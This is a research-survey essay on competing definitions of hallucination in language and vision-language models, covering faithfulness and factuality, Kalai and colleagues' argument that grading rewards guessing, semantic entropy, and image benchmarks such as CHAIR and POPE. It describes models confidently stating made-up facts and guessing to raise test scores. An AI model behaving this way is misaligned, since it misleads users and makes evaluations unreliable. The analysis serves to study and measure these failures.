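# How to define hallucination in language and vision models, and whether the definition should depend on the use

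## What does "hallucination" mean when said of an AI model?

In artificial intelligence, "hallucination" is the usual name for fluent output that nothing supports, such as a wrong date of birth that a chatbot states confidently, or a translation unrelated to the original sentence. In *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) gathered 333 papers that define the term and found little agreement among them. Much of the disagreement is about what has to support an output.

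A summary can contain a detail that is true but missing from the source, so whether it has an error depends on whether it is checked against the source or against the world. The BBC published an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the vote to become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. Suppose a program summarizes it as "Zac Goldsmith will stand in the 2016 London mayoral election." The sentence is true, because the election took place in 2016, but the article doesn't mention the year. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) found the unsupported "2016" both in a program's summary of that article and in the one written by the BBC's own journalist.

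### Why a model can write what nothing supports

A language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the tokens so far, then picks one and repeats. Developers set these probabilities mainly by *pretraining*, in which they adjust the program until it predicts a very large body of text well. That text shows what people wrote but doesn't label it true or false, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* lists this lack of labels among the origins of false statements.

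For the London article, one program that Maynez and colleagues ran produced a line about "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin's bid to become Labour's candidate" in the 2016 election. The year is right, but the party is wrong, and there is no Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin. The same procedure produced all of these details, and they all look like things a news summary would contain.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts from statistics. Even if the training text held no errors, they prove, a model that fits it well will still produce some. Mix valid statements half and half with random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort the mixture. Then

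error rate ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which they argue is small after pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has no basis for sorting the ones that its training text lacks, and the share sorted wrongly nears one half. Each right date has 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The bound then approaches 1, meaning that nearly every such statement comes out false. Facts that occur only once are a problem too: if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the pretrained model to hallucinate, in their sense of producing plausible falsehoods, on at least a fifth of birthdays.

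Later training could teach a model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. Most award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, a guess would raise the expected score only if it were more likely to be right than wrong.

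A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. It generates the answer token by token, and common phrases can outweigh what the image shows. Given a photograph of a green banana, a model might output "yellow" because "yellow" and "banana" appear together so often in writing. Researchers call this influence a language prior. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, name it as a likely cause of unsupported descriptions, along with noisy training data and a poor match between how the model handles images and how it handles words.

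### From wanted detail to unwanted falsehood

"Hallucination" was not a criticism when the word entered the field. In *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination*, Mjolsness (1986) designed a network that generates fingerprint-like patterns, aiming to turn noisy prints into clean ones. Baker and Kanade (2000), in *Hallucinating Faces*, had a similar aim for surveillance pictures. Their program turned a few shots of a face, each 12 by 16 pixels, into one image of 96 by 128, which has 64 times as many pixels as each shot. They wrote that the additional pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated".

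Baker and Kanade's program enlarged pictures of faces, adding eyebrows and lips for which the input held little evidence. It filled them in from photographs of other people, and on a set of mostly outdoor scenes it did worse than ordinary interpolation. Although the invented detail was welcome, Baker and Kanade still measured its error against the original sharp photographs. They also remarked that a person trying to recognise the face would be much more confident with the enlarged picture, although the enlargement had added no new information. That extra confidence is harmless in a family album but less obviously harmless in a police investigation.

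By the late 2010s researchers were using "hallucination" for errors. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) ran the German subtitle *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you") through neural systems trained on other kinds of text. The system trained on translations of the Koran returned "Take heed of your own souls," and the one trained on software text returned "Switches to paused." An older statistical system returned "Schaue by dich around", where the leftover German makes it obvious that something has gone wrong. Errors are harder to notice in fluent output, and Koehn and Knowles worried that it could mislead people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text.

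Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word only for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, used it in much the same way, for translations that are fluent but unrelated to the source. This is a narrow sense. Koehn and Knowles report a system that translated a phrase about police closing in on a man as "police stabbed him". The mistake is serious, but the translation is plainly related to its source, so it would probably not count as a hallucination under Müller and colleagues' wording.

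Research on summaries considerably widened the term's meaning. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacks support in the input document, even if the summary is true and well written. Three trained annotators judged five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four by programs and one by a journalist. Counting only words that all three annotators marked, more than 70% of each program's summaries contained a hallucination, as did 76.9% of the journalists'. The journalists had written their summaries as introductions to the articles and drew on outside knowledge, which Maynez and colleagues presumed to be true and did not check. Since the definition flags journalists about as often as programs, it clearly measures something other than truth.

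Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, reviewed summarisation, translation, dialogue and several other tasks. They defined hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", and called this the most inclusive and standard definition. It covers some odd cases. If a model reproduces a real person's email address from its training text, they count that as a form of hallucination, because the address was not in the source input. But the address may be correct, and that is why revealing it causes harm.

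When chatbots arrived, people began asking questions without supplying a source document, so the output is now compared with the world. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" in this sense when they write of "overconfident, plausible falsehoods". Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions from outside computer science before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and many afterwards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, still include output that departs from the user's input or from the model's own earlier text, but they observe that recent research mostly concerns conflicts with fact. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, adds that the word's meaning began to vary from one user to the next once the public took it up.

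Some definitions still use standards other than truth. In the theoretical framework that *Innovation* (2026) adopts, a model that learned from Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are not in Wikipedia, whether or not they are true.

Some people would rather drop the word. Maleki and colleagues relay a complaint from the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that a program has no senses to deceive it, and that the metaphor adds to the stigma of mental illness. Proposed replacements include "fabrication" and "confabulation". A new term would still need a definition, and people would still disagree about what it should include.

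### Faithful, factual, both or neither

The *reference* is whatever an evaluator checks an output against. For the London summary, it could be the BBC article or the public record of the election. The evaluator checks one *claim* at a time. A claim is a single statement, such as "the election is in 2016", that the evaluator can judge true, false or undecidable against the reference. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) build their account on these two ideas in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*.

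*Faithfulness* is agreement with the source that the model received. The claim that Goldsmith will stand for mayor is faithful because the article reports that he won the nomination. *Factuality* is agreement with facts about the world. The year "2016" is factual because Londoners did vote that year, but it is not faithful because the article neither states the year nor gives enough information to work it out. The same summary can therefore pass a factuality check and fail a faithfulness check without an error in either.

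Even the first verdict is open to some doubt. The article mentions that the sitting mayor would step down "next year", and Maynez and colleagues exempt anything a reader can infer from the document. An evaluator who treated the date of publication as part of the document could therefore infer 2016 and conclude that the summary contains no hallucination.

A summary can also be faithful to its source but false, as it would be if the BBC had misprinted the number of votes cast and the summary repeated the misprint. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user supplies a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might call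 it correct.

Ji and colleagues divide unfaithful output into two kinds. An *intrinsic hallucination* contradicts the source, as when a summary calls Goldsmith the Labour candidate although he seeks the Conservative nomination in the article. An *extrinsic hallucination* adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the added "2016". Maynez and colleagues define the terms slightly differently. For them, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, and an extrinsic one brings in material from outside. Under their definition, a program's phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is intrinsic, because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor. Under Ji and colleagues' definition the phrase looks extrinsic, because the article doesn't rule out that Khan once held the office.

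Two further terms concern what an output lacks. An *omission* leaves out something the user needed. The London summary, for example, never mentions Goldsmith's party, which matters to anyone deciding how to vote. An omission can do harm even when every claim in the summary is true and well supported. Zhang and colleagues treat incomplete answers as a separate problem from hallucination, such as a reply that promises four steps for changing a tyre and stops after two. *Abstention* is declining to answer or saying that the answer cannot be determined, as when a system asked for the year of the election replies that the article does not contain it. Zhang and colleagues list an "I don't know" reply to an answerable question among the faults of language models, whereas Kalai and colleagues want tests to stop penalising such replies when the model is uncertain.

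Maynez and colleagues do not think the added "2016" is a defect. They accept additions that improve a summary and are factual given the document and background knowledge, and they point out that a good sports report also draws on what its writer knows about the game. They acknowledge that the field had reached no consensus on this. The best argument for strictness comes from their own results, in which over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations they examined in the programs' summaries were wrong. The proportion will be different for current systems than for those of 2020, but a reader who has only the summary cannot tell a correct addition from an invented one. Ji and colleagues found that tolerance for hallucination was very low in summaries and higher in open-ended conversation, where a reply also has to be engaging.

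It may also depend on the reader. Someone glancing at the news isn't harmed by the extra year and may find it useful, but the same sentence gives a faulty record to a clerk who has to record exactly what the article contained, perhaps for a libel case. So there are two questions to settle: what the word "hallucination" should cover, and whether the answer depends on who is using the system and for what.

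## What do the competing definitions disagree about?

Having several definitions of hallucination would do little harm if researchers always stated which one they were using, but most don't. In *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) searched an archive of research on language processing and kept 103 papers that deal with hallucination at some length. Only 44 of them define the term, but 87 try to measure it, so at least 43 try to measure hallucination without defining it.

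Existing definitions vary a lot. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues list eight attributes that occur in them, such as a confident tone or a conflict with the source, and count 31 different frameworks built from these. They define one attribute, "plausibility", as the degree to which a text appears incorrect or unbelievable, which is nearly the opposite of what Kalai and colleagues mean by a plausible falsehood.

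They also surveyed 171 people, about three quarters of them academics, and found another 12 frameworks in the answers. One respondent defined hallucination as "When the model confidently states something that is not true". Another's definition required only that the response be believable and have no basis in fact. A believable falsehood stated hesitantly would meet only the second definition. More than 92% of respondents considered hallucination a weakness of language models, while about 12% connected it with creativity. Because the researchers recruited people through email, social media and a selection of American universities, the survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each opinion is.

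Maleki and colleagues searched more widely, using 14 databases that cover medicine, law and other fields. Even within machine translation, they found the same phenomenon described as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate" and "abnormal and unrelated". These descriptions aren't equivalent, since a translation that drops half a sentence is inadequate but still relevant. (ChatGPT 3.5 wrote their summaries of what each field's definitions have in common, so the definitions listed in the appendix are better evidence.) One medical paper in the appendix uses "hallucination" for inaccurate facts that a model "falsely believes to be correct". This adds a condition about the model itself, which no one can check by reading the output.

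### Hallucination and omission as logic

Some of the confusion goes away if the task is simple enough. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) starts with programs that turn a database record, such as one describing a restaurant with Italian food and low prices, into a sentence. The sentence should express everything in the record and nothing else, so the record is clearly the reference. Van Deemter asks whether the sentence follows logically from the record, and whether the record follows from the sentence. If neither follows from the other, he also asks whether they contradict each other.

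He compares the resulting classes with two earlier schemes. Ji and colleagues divide hallucination into intrinsic and extrinsic. Dušek and Kasner call it hallucination when the output doesn't follow from the input, and omission when the input doesn't follow from the output.

| Output | Class in van Deemter's scheme | Ji and colleagues | Dušek and Kasner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" | 0: each follows from the other | no error | no error |
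| "x is an Italian restaurant" | 1: output too weak | no category | omission |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | 2: output too strong | extrinsic | hallucination |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | 3a: neither follows, no contradiction | extrinsic | both |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | 3b: contradiction | intrinsic | both |

Each of the earlier schemes groups together errors that a diner would want to distinguish. Ji and colleagues treat "a veggie restaurant" as the same kind of error as "an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", although the first also leaves out the cuisine and the price. Dušek and Kasner give "a veggie restaurant" and "an affordable Norwegian restaurant" the same label, although the first may be true and the second contradicts the record (assuming a restaurant has only one cuisine). Van Deemter also sets aside empty outputs such as "x is Italian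 or not", which follow from any record, and self-contradictory ones such as "x is a veggie steak restaurant".

Van Deemter acknowledges that this classification has limits. Ordinary language is vague, so it isn't clear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a record of a temperature above 22 °C. It is also figurative, and a checker who took "wall-to-wall sunshine" literally might object that the weather data include nothing about walls. The classes don't measure how much information is missing or what it is about, so "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same class, 3a, as "x is a veggie restaurant". They don't measure severity either, and van Deemter says that a system advising doctors would also need to distinguish errors that matter medically from errors that don't.

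In a pilot study on advertisements, he and his colleagues had a different problem with added details that were very probably true given the input but didn't strictly follow from it. He leaves open whether these are hallucinations. They encouraged annotators to overlook gratuitous praise such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a dissatisfied customer would have trouble proving it false in court. The annotators were then judging whether a statement was likely to be true and whether anyone could hold the advertiser to it, instead of applying the logical scheme.

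The largest limit of checking whether an output follows from the input is that chatbot users often supply little to check against. Someone who asks for an essay, for example, gives no record for the essay to express. Treating all the training text as the input doesn't solve this in classical logic, because, as van Deemter notes, that text contradicts itself. Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so no output would ever count as a hallucination. Avoiding this result would require a non-classical logic. For open-ended tasks, he thinks evaluators have to ask instead whether the output is true, and perhaps whether it is informative enough, but he doubts that they can always answer objectively.

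### Reference, support and tone

Evaluators therefore have to choose a reference before they can apply any definition, and the choice depends on the task. For *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) built a test with nine tasks and selected a reference for each. They check summaries against the source text, imported software packages against the official Python index, and scientific citations against a search engine for papers. They acknowledge that truth can be plural and that a different reference might lead to a different verdict.

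A second dispute is about content that the reference neither supports nor contradicts. Ravichander and colleagues count it as hallucination in summaries, even if it is true. They examined 100 hallucinated statements in summaries by the better models and found that 83% misrepresented the source and 17% brought in outside facts. A rule that allowed true outside facts would have removed at most about a sixth of these errors. The choice of rule would matter far more for OLMo 7B, a small model, because outside facts made up 46% of its errors in a sample of 50.

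*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from Ji and colleagues' earlier survey but changes their meanings. Intrinsic hallucination now includes content that the input doesn't support, as well as content that contradicts it. Extrinsic hallucination now means inconsistency with the training data. The "2016" in the summary of the Goldsmith article was extrinsic under the survey's definition but looks intrinsic under the new one, because the article doesn't support it and the training data probably do.

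The third dispute is over whether a hallucination must sound plausible or confident. Ji and colleagues include nonsense in their definition, while Kalai and colleagues include only plausible falsehoods and remark that the best models rarely produce nonsense. It is less clear whether the falsehood must also sound confident. In its announcement of Kalai and colleagues' paper, OpenAI first describes hallucinations as answers that a model "confidently generates", then as statements that are plausible but false, and later equates the hallucination rate with the error rate. The answer "Possibly 15 June, but I'm not sure" might be a hallucination under the second description, but it is not one under the first.

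Confidence matters because people are more likely to act on a confident error. Interconnects' *Specifying hallucinations*, an early blog post on the subject, similarly argues that a model would be much less of a problem if it sounded unsure when it was wrong. But a wrong dose of medicine is still wrong if the model hedges. A count of false statements would therefore include hedged ones, while a measure of how often users are misled might not.

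### Does it matter what the model knows?

Comparing the output with a reference can settle all these disputes. Other definitions also depend on facts about the model that produced the output, such as what its training text contained or whether it would give the same answer again. Under these definitions, two models can produce the same false sentence and only one of them counts as hallucinating.

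*Conflict with the training data.* Bang and colleagues give the training data the largest role in their definition. They call output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or with the input, and they treat its truth as a separate matter, factuality. Suppose a model whose training data end in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. It answers Tokyo, which is wrong because the Paris games have taken place since. Bang and colleagues don't consider this a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. A true answer can also be a hallucination under their definition. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks what location the document gives, "Paris" is true but inconsistent with the input.

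This distinction does not matter to a user who books a flight to the wrong city, but Bang and colleagues argue that the two problems need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is uncertain reduces invented answers but adds no knowledge, whereas access to newer documents can correct outdated facts. They also argue that truth can be hard to establish and even controversial, while an evaluator can in principle check what the training data contain.

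Training data are hard to check in practice, so Bang and colleagues use indirect tests. They ask about facts in Wikipedia, assuming that nearly every advanced model has learned from it. They also ask about things that don't exist, such as an invented Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse, which no training text should describe. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the Wikipedia assumption is imperfect for long answers.

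Bang and colleagues also exempt anything that some part of the training data supports. This exempts many falsehoods, because large collections of web text contain support for them. Ravichander and colleagues searched for the names of non-existent software packages that eight models had tried to import. For Llama-3-70B, 21 of 29 invented names occurred in a large public collection of web text. For OLMo, the only one of the eight whose developers had published its training data, the figure was 28 of 73. Often the name belonged to a private file in someone's project or to a function inside another package.

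Bang and colleagues could answer that the appearance of a name in someone's code doesn't support the claim that anyone can install a package of that name. That seems to me the right reading of their rule, but it means an evaluator has to interpret each passage of the training text, not just search it.

Ravichander and colleagues avoid the problem by defining hallucination separately from its cause. They call a statement a hallucination if it conflicts with established knowledge or with the supplied text, and then classify it by what the training data contained. In Type A errors the data contained the correct fact, in Type B they contained a wrong fact or one taken out of context, and in Type C they contained neither. The invented packages that were found in web text are Type B. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the error was usually Type A, because the right one was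 in the data.

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination as guessing under uncertainty, but their formal definition covers any plausible output that contains at least one plausible falsehood, whether or not the model was guessing. A model that repeats a popular misconception it has learned, without any uncertainty, therefore hallucinates too. Kalai and colleagues list such errors separately, under "garbage in, garbage out".

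They also discuss the competing definition, which counts output as a hallucination if it isn't grounded in the training data or the prompt. Their proof also applies to this definition, because it assumes that the training data contain no errors, and a false statement can't be grounded in entirely true data. So the two definitions differ on false statements only when the training data contain errors, as real training data do.

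This definition is coarse. It counts a biography with one wrong date the same as one with twenty. It also doesn't cover the case where a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles, since nothing in the question or the answer is false. Kalai and colleagues concede both points but defend the simplification as practical, because a test that at least separates wrong answers from "I don't know" improves on one that only separates right from wrong.

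*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulation as a kind of hallucination in which the answer is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers the program uses to pick its words. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D.

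To detect this, they ask the same question about ten times and group the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong in one group. In the simplest version of the method they then compute

semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all the answers mean the same, the result is 0. If they divide evenly among three meanings, it is log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. A high value suggests confabulation. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, the fuller version ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a method that looks at exact wording. Grouping takes judgement, though. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and to "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different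 meanings and flagged a correct answer.

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes this test. Farquhar raised this problem in a University of Oxford news release (2024), describing the most dangerous failures as those in which a system is "confident and systematic". His group responds that the word "hallucination" has come to cover almost every way of being wrong. The group's blog post, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (OATML, 2024), says there is no reason to expect one mechanism behind all of these errors. This is a good reason to have a separate word for confabulation, but it would be a poor reason to test only for confabulation, which the group doesn't propose.

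*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that language models are "indifferent to the truth of their outputs" and that "bullshit" describes their falsehoods better than "hallucination" does. The paper takes the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters, who don't care what the facts are, from liars, who misrepresent them.

*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a publisher's community site, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies to agents and a language model isn't one. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer this because they distinguish two kinds of bullshit. As Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, hard bullshit involves an attempt to deceive people about what one is doing, while soft bullshit is anything produced without regard for the truth, which requires no intention.

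But this answer makes the term very broad. Frankfurt held that bullshit need not be false, as a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* shows. If every output of a language model comes from the same indifferent process, the right answers are bullshit too. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can accept that, since they are describing the whole activity of these models, but nobody can then use their term to count errors. The results of Farquhar and colleagues also give some reason to doubt that the process is indifferent. The variation in a model's answers helps to predict which of them are wrong, so the process has some relation to truth. Counting errors won't settle whether that amounts to any regard for truth, which is a philosophical question.

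### One wrong birthday

Three versions of one example show how far these positions differ. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday, including 15 June. In the first version, we assume that no training text gives 15 June as his birthday. In the second, a web page in the training data gives that date by mistake, and the model repeats it every time. In the third, the training data contain no date for his birthday, and the model happens to guess the right one.

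| Position | Wrong date, changes each time | Wrong date, learned from a web page | Right date, by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible falsehood (Kalai and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| Conflict with established knowledge (Ravichander and colleagues) | yes | yes, Type B | no |
| Inconsistent with the training data (Bang and colleagues) | yes | no | probably yes |
| Confabulation (Farquhar and colleagues) | yes | no | no |
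| Bullshit (Hicks, Humphries and Slater) | yes | yes | yes |

Everyone counts the actual case as hallucination, and the stock examples are mostly of this kind, which may be why the disagreement is easy to overlook. The "probably" for Bang and colleagues reflects their wording. A date that is right by luck doesn't contradict the training data, but nothing in the data supports it, and they want a model to decline when it lacks the information. Definitions that require a source, however, don't clearly classify any of the three cases, because the user supplied no source.

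For someone who wants to send a birthday card, the two wrong dates are equally bad and the lucky guess causes no problem. But for a developer, the learned error needs better data, and the lucky guess is a concern because guessing the same way will produce a wrong date for nearly everyone else. A definition that refers to the model is therefore more useful for repairing a system than for telling its users how often it will mislead them.

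### What the reader makes of it

None of these definitions mentions the reader, although a text can mislead without saying anything false. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that leaves out a hurricane. Listeners will infer that none is coming, because a forecast would normally mention one. He also borrows a half-truth from work on the logic of lying, in which a man boasts of his permanent position at a company without adding that it is almost bankrupt. To classify such cases, an evaluator has to consider what the audience will conclude.

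In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) ask users to rate ten statements after a session with a chatbot, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The statements form five pairs, one each on factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. Each pair has a favourable statement, rated p, and an unfavourable one, rated n, and its score is (p − n)/4. The total is the average of the five scores and ranges from −1 to +1.

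If the chatbot gives 15 June as Kalai's birthday, the same answer could get different accuracy scores from different people. A stranger who finds it convincing might rate "The response was factually reliable" at +2 and the statement about false information at −2, for an accuracy score of +1. Kalai would presumably give the opposite ratings, for a score of −1.

In one study, 193 adults with no professional experience in AI development each tried two of five chatbots. They asked about things they could check and set traps, such as a question about an invented chemist. Users agreed in 43.8% of the ratings that the chatbot had presented false information in a confident and misleading manner, but in only 22.8% that it had frequently generated false information. This suggests that users were bothered more by how the errors were presented than by how many there were, although the traps make the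 figures a poor guide to everyday use.

Users can't report errors they don't notice, so a chatbot whose errors all go unnoticed would get an excellent score. Müller, Steiger and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that the scale is meant to measure only perceived reliability and that evaluators should use it only alongside objective tests. They have not yet compared their scores with any such test. They write that the scale should be renamed or restructured if its correlation with factual precision is below 0.2.

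The scale therefore gives less support to a reader-based definition than its name suggests. The study still describes hallucination as something in the output, a response that is fluent but incorrect, incoherent, poorly grounded or misleading. Of these, only "misleading" depends on a reader. The study does support measuring how errors appear to readers as well as counting them, since the same wrong date does more damage when nobody notices it.

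### Would another word help?

Much of this disagreement would remain under a different name, but the proposed names aren't neutral either. In the survey by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, about 54% of respondents preferred "hallucination" or had no alternative. Among the rest, "fabrication" was the most popular choice, at about 40%. One respondent objected that "fabrication" suggests intent and preferred "confabulation", which means creating a false memory without intending to deceive.

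Maleki and colleagues are wary of "confabulation" because, like "delusion", it is linked to mental illness, so it wouldn't end the complaint about stigma. They favour "fabrication", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalization". The last two describe causes of errors. Stochastic parroting means repeating the training data or their patterns without understanding, which fits a wrong date copied from a web page better than a date that appears nowhere. Using it as a general name would mean assuming an explanation before investigating the error.

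"Confabulation" is already acquiring conflicting definitions, as "hallucination" did. One source in Maleki and colleagues' list uses it for any answer that sounds plausible but is incorrect. Farquhar and colleagues narrowed it to answers that are wrong and arbitrary. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that a model gives without enough knowledge to support them. A lucky guess at Kalai's birthday would be a confabulation under this last definition, but not under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, because the guess is right.

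## What counts as hallucination when the model is describing an image?

When a model describes a photograph, an evaluator can check the description against the photograph. A question about someone's birthday provides nothing to check the answer against. Checking whether a photograph shows a surfboard, for example, seems easy. Early work on image captions counted only one kind of error as hallucination, naming an object that is not in the picture. Researchers have since extended the word to many other errors, including some claims that an evaluator can't check from the photograph.

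### Objects that aren't there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured this error with a pair of ratios that they named CHAIR:

CHAIRi = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with an invented object ÷ all captions

For a photograph of a woman using a phone, one program wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but there is no bench. One of the three objects the caption names is invented, so CHAIRi is 1/3. CHAIRs is 1 because the only caption contains an invented object. The caption scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a common measure of quality that compares a caption with ones that people wrote. A caption that left out the bench scored only 0.54.

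To compute the ratios, a program looks for words that stand for any of 80 types of object in MSCOCO, a collection of labelled photographs. It counts "player" as a person but doesn't count "hot dog" as a dog. An object is present if it appears in the photograph's labels or in the captions that people wrote for it. The captioning systems of 2018 wrote sentences of about nine words. Depending on the system, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions named an object that wasn't present (CHAIRs). These objects usually suited the scene, such as a surfboard on a beach.

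CHAIR checks for only 80 types of object. Sandcastles aren't among them, so a caption that invents one can still get a perfect score. CHAIR also treats any listed object without a label as absent. If a caption mentions a laptop inside a closed bag, CHAIR counts the laptop as invented, although nobody can tell from the picture whether it is there. Ji and colleagues call an object an intrinsic hallucination if it is wrong or definitely absent, and an extrinsic one if nobody can verify it from the image.

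Neither ratio counts omissions. Rohrbach and colleagues accept that leaving out an important object is also a failure, but they point out that captions are summaries. They also cite a study in which visually impaired people differed over whether they preferred complete captions or correct ones.

CHAIR became harder to use when vision-language models began writing longer descriptions. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) used two prompts to get captions from LLaVA, an early open model. With "Generate a short caption of the image", 32.7% of the captions contained an invented object (CHAIRs). With "Provide a brief description of the given image", 62.7% did. The second prompt also produced longer captions, about 91 words instead of 64, so each caption had more chances to include an invented object.

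Li and colleagues therefore asked models yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE, has six questions for each of 500 photographs, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones. Answering "yes" about an absent object counts as a hallucination. They choose the absent objects at random in the easiest version, and in the hardest they choose objects that often appear alongside what is in the picture, such as a keyboard when there is a mouse. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly in the easiest version and 74.4% in the hardest.

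The main score in POPE is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

LLaVA's tendency to answer "yes" weakens one argument for POPE, that its scores depend less on the wording of the prompt than CHAIRi scores do. Li and colleagues tried four wordings of the POPE question on LLaVA, and its F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69, while four wordings of the request for a caption moved its CHAIRi between 10.5% and 18.8%. But with the standard wording, LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95% of the POPE questions. A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is about 0.67 whatever the wording.

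Some of the labels are also wrong or unclear. *RePOPE* (2025) rechecked all 500 photographs and found that, among the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% had the wrong answer and another 13.8% had no clear one, often because the picture showed something similar or related. A model could therefore lose marks for correctly denying that a photograph contained a motorcycle. The "no" answers were more reliable, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% unclear.

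### Colours, counts and arithmetic

Li and colleagues left the number, attributes and positions of objects for future work. *HallusionBench* (2023) went further, with 1,129 questions about 346 figures, including charts, maps, geometry and famous optical illusions. Many of the questions come in control pairs. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) notes that a pair can set a true claim beside a false one, and that some of the images are edited copies. If an edit changes the right answer, a model that answers from memory will give the same answer for both images and get one wrong.

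Liu and colleagues regard their definition of hallucination as a change from earlier ones. Earlier schemes looked for mismatches between the text and the image, whereas *HallusionBench* treats hallucination as a conflict between the image and what the model learned from text. It distinguishes "language hallucination", in which learned expectations override the image, from "visual illusion", in which the model misinterprets the image itself. Two models could give the same wrong answer for these different reasons, and a reader could not tell which reason applied from the answer to a single question.

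Other researchers classified errors by their content. Rani, Rawte and colleagues (2024) ran eight models on pictures that the New York Times had posted on Twitter. Four annotators went through 2,000 examples and then agreed on eight types:

- contextual guessing, or adding unrelated things
- identity incongruity, or getting a person's identity wrong
- geographic erratum, or a wrong guess about a place
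- visual illusion, in which something in the image misleads the model
- gender anomaly
- failure to tell two or more things apart
- wrong reading of text in the image
- numeric discrepancy, or a wrong count

The list of eight types leaves out the rarer ones they found. Their description of caption hallucination includes omitting important parts of the image, which CHAIR doesn't count as hallucination, but none of the eight types covers omission.

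*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the broadest of these lists, which has twelve types and comes from an earlier benchmark called MHALO. Six types are errors of perception: a wrong object, misread text, or a wrong number, colour, shape or position for a single thing. The other six are errors of reasoning, including wrong comparisons between several objects, faulty logic, arithmetic mistakes, misuse of outside knowledge and misunderstanding the question. Under this scheme, a model that reads the sides of a rectangle correctly from a diagram but multiplies them wrongly has hallucinated, even though it made no mistake about the image. Misunderstanding the question also counts as hallucination here, but Kalai and colleagues' definition leaves it out.

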